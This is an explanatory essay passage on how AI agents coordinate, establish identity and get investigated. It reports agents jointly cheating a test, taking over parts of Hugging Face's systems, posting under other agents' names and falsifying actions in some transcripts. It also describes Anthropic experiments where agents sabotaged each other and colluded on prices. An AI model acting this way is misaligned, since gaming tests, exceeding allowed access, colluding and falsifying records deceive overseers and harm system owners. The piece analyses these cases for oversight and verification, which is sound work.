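The agents developed conventions such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other. One agent wanted to replace a shared file whose owner had stopped responding. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. These conventions worked when agents chose to respect them, but nothing enforced them.

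For most of this time, any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. An agent then published a public key under its name and began signing messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed only that a message came from the agent that had first claimed the name, not that the agent had a right to the name or that its instructions were sensible. At least one agent verified signatures before relying on them, while another acted on a signed message without checking it.

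The agents organised their attack on 11 July and introduced signatures two days later, so they cooperated on a large scale before they could verify who was speaking.

They could do so because they were not rivals. METR estimates that about 95% were copies of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Most wanted to cheat the same test, and one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some situations. METR found very little explicit trading of favours and did not notice agents free-riding on others' work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents A and B couldn't expect such generosity from each other, so the incident doesn't show that rivals would come to trust each other by exchanging messages.

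### When agents' goals conflict

Copies of one model can sabotage each other if their instructions conflict. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers recreated a problem they had seen in real use. They told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised harmful code as a rival's work.

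This resembles a security dilemma because no agent had set out to harm another, but their goals were incompatible, since the finished program could be in only one language. Some groups worked out that the others were following different instructions, then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. Not all of the newest models were more peaceful from the start, and some locked the others out before reversing course. But 98% of the 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

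The agents reached the truces easily partly because none of them had much to lose by asking for human help. But A and B have no common owner to settle their dispute, and each might suspect that the other's apology was a trick.

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Price agreements are unusually easy to verify, because any seller can see at once if another has cut its price. Agreements about intrusion tools would be harder to verify, because there is no comparable public record.

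All of these experiments used Anthropic's own models. Agents built by different developers may deal with each other differently, and there is little evidence of how they do so outside experiments. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warned in 2025 that no framework required or enabled developers to test their agents together, and it proposed neutral sites for testing agents from different companies. SIPRI also described a hypothetical case in which two states' cyber agents each learn that aggression works best and drive each other into a spiral.

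### What an outside investigator can establish

A developer could try to reassure its rivals by letting outsiders inspect its agents. METR's work on the July incident shows how much access an investigator can get when a developer cooperates, and how much a rival would still have to take on trust.

Two METR employees and a contractor worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and did not accept payment. They read agents' private reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, then added a much larger set after they pointed out gaps. METR tested whether the final set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the set for the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the main message board. A rival would find this check more convincing than OpenAI's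 own assurance, because the messages gave METR a separate record to compare with the transcripts.

Other parts of the investigation depended on OpenAI. The company chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly. It also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. The agents had falsified actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious tests.

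Coe and Vaynman's problem arises here in a commercial form. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI withheld some figures and limited how much of the agents' reasoning could be quoted directly. A competitor would want these details to judge how dangerous the agents were, but could also use them to improve its own agents. METR could see more than it published, so it partly served as the neutral inspector that Coe and Vaynman suggest. To accept METR's conclusions, a competitor would have to trust both METR and the records OpenAI supplied.

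The investigation was also too slow to prevent anything. Agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems within a day of finding the weakness, while METR published its report more than six weeks later. METR would like future investigations to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Such tracing could help a developer build safer agents, but a rival would still need a faster way to check what those agents were currently doing.

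METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards and planned repairs would work. A rival would care most about that question, because it could predict little about the next model from a truthful account of what happened in July. To answer it, investigators would need continuing access to new models and the right to choose what they examined. Two rival developers could each send investigators to the other's premises, but each would then have to decide how much its competitor's investigators could safely see.
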